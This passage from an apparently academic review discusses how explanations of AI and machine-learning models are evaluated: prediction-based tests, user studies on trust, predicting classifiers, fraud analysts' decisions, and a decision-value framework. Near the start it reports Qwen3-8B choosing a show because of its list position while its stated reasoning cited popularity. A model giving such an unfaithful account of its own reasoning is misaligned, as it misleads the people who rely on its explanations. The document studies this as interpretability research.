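Failed predictions are more informative about the path than successful ones. In another CHIVE investigation, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. Popularity may have played some part, but an explanation that omits the list order misses the main cause of the choice. The experimenter could establish this without knowing any of Qwen's internal steps.

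This supports using prediction as a minimum requirement. A claim that a model reached its answer by certain steps fails Lee and colleagues' standard of falsifiability if it implies nothing about what would happen under any change.

The requirement is fair only if the edits include some whose outcome depends on the claimed steps. For the loan models, leaving the debt field blank can reveal the order of the tests, but changing the figures on a complete application cannot. Mayne and colleagues chose realistic records to keep their test relevant, but a set of realistic, complete applications would exclude the only informative edit for these models.

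When no edit to the input can distinguish two decision paths, an experimenter can ask for predictions about the effects of changes inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues barred their predictors from making such changes because the results would have nearly given away the answers, but an experimenter could make the changes and ask an observer to predict the results. With loan model B, for example, the observer could predict which test runs next when the experimenter forces the debt result to "pass". To check that prediction, the experimenter has to recognise an income test inside the model, which is easy in a decision tree and much harder in a large network.

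## Studies with human users

Most explanations are meant for people, so researchers also test them on people. Participants rate explanations, predict a model's outputs, or use explanations to help them make decisions, such as whether to block a payment.

Participants' ratings of an explanation measure how plausible they find it. The ratings are evidence about the model only if participants can check the explanation against the model, and they usually cannot. If participants can accurately predict the model's behaviour, they have learned something true about it, but several decision paths may produce the same behaviour. If participants make better decisions with an explanation, it has helped them with the task, but it can help without being true of the model. For example, a loan officer might catch an error in an applicant's income because an explanation highlighted that figure, even if the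 model never used it.

### Trust and prior knowledge

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) studied how trust changes when an explanation's faithfulness conflicts with people's expectations. They showed explanations of image classifiers to 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, who rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). Each explanation highlighted part of an image and came with a faithfulness score, described as the share of similar inputs on which the explanation and the model give about the same output. The researchers made up both the highlights and the scores, so they could pair a very high or very low score with a highlight on either the relevant or an irrelevant area.

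One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, which doctors can do and students usually cannot. Another was to tell male from female monarch butterflies, which the researchers taught only the students to do. The table shows how much average trust rose when the highlight was on the relevant area, and when the faithfulness score was high.

| Group and task | Relevant area, high score | Relevant area, low score | High score, relevant area | High score, irrelevant area |
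|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, butterflies (experts) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students, X-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Doctors, butterflies (laypeople) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Experts' trust depended on where the highlight was. All four effects of its location were statistically significant, and none of the effects of the faithfulness score on experts was. Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople rely on faithfulness instead, but only one of the four results for laypeople (0.80) was significant. They give their significance threshold as 0.0001, but the results they mark as significant fit a threshold of about 0.0014, which is 0.05 divided by their 36 tests.

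A doctor has good reason to reject a model if a faithful explanation shows that it relied on the wrong part of the lung. The low-score cases are more worrying, because a highlight with a faithfulness of about 0.05 is almost no evidence about the model, yet doctors' trust still rose by 1.11 points when the highlight was in the expected place. The study is small, with one image for each combination in each task, but it supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausible but unfaithful explanations.

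### Learning to predict a classifier

Prediction is a harder test, because participants can be wrong. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and analysed about 240 for each of three tasks:

- Huskies and wolves: the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and the explanations might reveal this.
- Leaves: the classifier separated two plant families whose leaves non-experts cannot tell apart by shape.
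- Foxes: a network trained on ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to learn when it would fail.

In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new images. Some also saw an attribution map with each training image, but nobody saw one during the test, because a map could give away the answer. In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier got half of the images wrong, so recognising the animal was not enough to predict its answers. A control group saw maps of visually striking areas, produced without using the classifier.

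The measure of usefulness was

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them,

combined over the three rounds. A value above 1 means the explanations helped. Asterisks mark the methods that were significantly better than no explanation.

| Explanation shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
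| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

After the last round of the task with huskies and wolves, participants trained with Grad-CAM explanations correctly predicted 84.1% of the model's answers, compared with 62.9% for those trained without explanations. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was the only method that helped significantly in two tasks, and no method helped in the task with foxes.

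Colin and colleagues then compared each method's utility with its deletion score, which measures how fast the classifier's confidence falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed. They found a weak, possibly negative relation, and some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. This evidence is limited because each task had only six methods, which differ in more than faithfulness. It still counts against using deletion scores to predict usefulness, but it doesn't show that knowing the true decision path is useless, because deletion scores don't measure whether an explanation recovers that path.

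The researchers explain the fox result by arguing that an attribution map shows people where to look but doesn't tell them which feature matters there. A highlighted ear, for example, could matter for its shape, size or colour. In support, they found that methods were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike, as they did for the foxes.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correctness itself matters by varying it and keeping everything else the same. The study used 200 people and artificial line graphs. Each graph wandered at random and contained one added bump, upward for class A and downward for class B. A heatmap marked the bump, but for some participants the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the heatmap covered the right place. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback,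 then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback but with the heatmap still visible. Guessing would score 50%.

| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 |

Large errors in the heatmap clearly did harm. With 70% or less of it in the right place, nobody scored above 75%. The effect of a small error is uncertain, since the interval for the difference between 85% and 100% runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Colin and colleagues' result therefore does not show that people do equally well with inaccurate explanations. Small differences between methods may not matter to users.

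Many people's predictions stayed near chance even with a perfect heatmap, and Baer and colleagues do not know why. The heatmap marked the bump, but people still had to work out that its direction mattered. Only 14 of the 51 people who saw perfect heatmaps could name the right pattern afterwards, and some participants who predicted well described a wrong one. They may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, but a researcher cannot tell from their predictions alone whether they understood it.

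The experiment used no model, so there was no decision path to recover. The researchers chose each graph's class when they drew the graph, then presented that class as an AI's decision. A heatmap is "correct" here if it marks the right stretch of the graph.

### Making decisions with an explanation

Being able to predict a model well does not always help people use it better. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 non-experts to judge whether an image classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw either a heatmap or three similar training images from the same class.

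On ImageNet photographs, some of them altered to fool the classifier, people judged 72.4% of labels correctly when shown only the confidence score and 72.6% when also shown Grad-CAM. Showing them similar images raised accuracy to 76.1%. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, similar images lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%, and one type of heatmap lowered it to 56.7%.

Nguyen and colleagues also included heatmaps from software that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using any information about the classifier. People who saw these heatmaps scored 72.1% on ImageNet and 61.7% on dogs, about as well as those who saw Grad-CAM. Accuracy on this task is therefore no evidence that Grad-CAM's information about the classifier helped.

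They then checked whether automatic scores could predict how well people did with a particular heatmap. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. The scores measured how well each heatmap matched a box people had drawn around the object, so this result concerns plausibility, not deletion scores. The comparison also used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, where the right response was always to accept the label. Some images had as few as two judgements per heatmap, and such noisy data would weaken any correlation.

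These participants had little at stake and no experience of the task. In a 2021 study of professional fraud analysts, Sérgio Jesus and colleagues reported that explanations made the analysts' decisions more accurate. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the study under more realistic conditions and found no such benefit (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2024).

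In both studies, the same three analysts reviewed card payments to the same online shop. The share of fraudulent payments fell from half in the earlier study to the real rate of 15% in the new one. The analysts could now also pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The main measure changed from accuracy to the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. The researchers assumed that approving a fraudulent order of $100 costs the shop $300, while blocking a genuine one costs $80, mostly because the customer may not complete the purchase.

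The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each explanation listed six features and coloured them by whether they pointed towards fraud. The analysts reviewed 500 payments under each condition.

| Information shown | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% |
| Data and model's risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% |
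| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% |
| With Saabas's method | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% |

The risk score made the analysts much faster. Adding explanations did not significantly change revenue or accuracy, and TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds and Saabas's method by about 14. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decisions more often with real explanations than with the risk score alone. Judged only by these ratings, the explanations would have appeared to work.

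Accuracy did not improve either, so the new measure alone cannot explain the different conclusion. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered most. The study also had only three participants, who saw the conditions in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP as the first explanation and the random and irrelevant features last. By then they may have learned to ignore explanations. The results are good evidence against a large benefit from explanations in this job, but they cannot show whether the explanations described the forest accurately.

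### How much an explanation could help

An explanation may fail to improve decisions because it is poor, because people use it badly, or because there was little to gain. To separate these cases, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give each decision a payoff and define three quantities. Let R be the best average payoff that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, X the available information about each case, and H the decision that a person makes without the explanation. Then

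theoretic value = R(X) − R(no information about the case)

human-complementary value = R(X) − R(H)

behavioural value = people's average payoff with the explanation − their average payoff without it.

The theoretic value is the most any explanation could add on this task, by helping someone use X perfectly. The human-complementary value is the part of that value that people's own decisions do not already capture. The behavioural value is what people actually gain from an explanation.

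Guo and colleagues use the example of a doctor who decides whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy on an ill patient, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy one, and 0.5 for no biopsy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45 of 100 patients are ill. Based on their records, 50 of the patients are high-risk, and 40 of these are ill. The other 50 are low-risk, and 5 of these are ill.

| Who decides | Biopsies | Ill patients among them | Average payoff |
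|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no information about individual patients | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Doctors without the explanation | 40 | 25 | 0.55 |
| Doctors with the explanation | 50 | 33 | 0.58 |
| Someone who makes perfect use of the records | 50 | 40 | 0.65 |

The theoretic value is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. Someone who saw only the doctors' unaided decisions could do no better than follow them, so R(H) is 0.55 and the human-complementary value is 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10. The behavioural value is 0.03, so the explanation gave the doctors less than a third of the possible improvement over their unaided decisions.

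The theoretic value is the same for every explanation, because it depends only on the task. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from the input and the prediction adds nothing for a perfect reasoner who already has both. Such an explanation can help people only because they do not make full use of the input and the prediction. To compare particular explanations, the framework also measures how much someone could achieve with the explanation alone.

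They applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They did this badly without help, so they had much room to improve. LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar examples raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no information to people's own judgements, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. Researchers could have predicted this result from a pilot study without explanations.

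Heatmaps that highlighted random words also improved people's detection of fake reviews by 7 points. The interval, 3 to 10 points, overlaps with the one for LIME. None of the three quantities depends on whether an explanation is true of the model, so a false explanation that leads to the same decisions gets the same value as a true one.

The framework could measure path recovery if the decision were about the model itself. Guo and colleagues include one such task, in which the judge uses features from a sparse autoencoder to decide whether a model was trained on toxic comments. Five features raised accuracy by 4 points, although a language model stood in for the human judge. But the definition of theoretic value does not suit every task of this kind. Suppose someone must decide whether a refusal came from loan model A or loan model B. The application and the answer do not help distinguish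 the models, so the theoretic value is 0, yet a list of the tests the model ran would identify it. The proof does not cover this case, because the list depends on the model as well as on the input and the prediction.

### Whether a true explanation has to be useful

Whether an explanation helps people does not show whether it is true. Random highlights helped people spot fake reviews, and explanations made fraud analysts more confident without improving their decisions. A true explanation can also be too complex to help. Colin and colleagues give the extreme case of an explanation that lists all of a classifier's parameters, which would be entirely faithful but unusable.

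Researchers who put use first can accept all this and still reply that an explanation has failed if nobody can use it. Guo and colleagues hold that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving human understanding, and they would judge explanations by the decisions people make with them. This is a strong reply, because a list of parameters can be true and still be no use to anyone, so truth cannot be the only standard. The fraud analysts also asked for something useful, an interface that would direct them to the relevant information and save time.

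But some people need an explanation to be true. An applicant who is refused a loan is entitled to know the factors the lender considered, so a false reason isn't enough, even if it prompts the applicant to improve their finances. A false explanation can also help people predict a model's answers only until conditions change. A clerk who wrongly believes that loan model B checks income first will predict its answers correctly on every complete application, but can predict wrongly when the debt field is blank.

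An experiment could test whether an explanation's truth affects how well people can use it. One group would get the correct order of the model's tests and another the reverse, in the same words and at the same length, and both would then answer questions about applications with missing fields. Baer and colleagues used this kind of control for the position of a heatmap. To use it for a decision path, researchers would need a model whose steps they already knew. The experiment would show whether people can use a true account of those steps, but researchers would need a separate test of whether an explanation method can find them.
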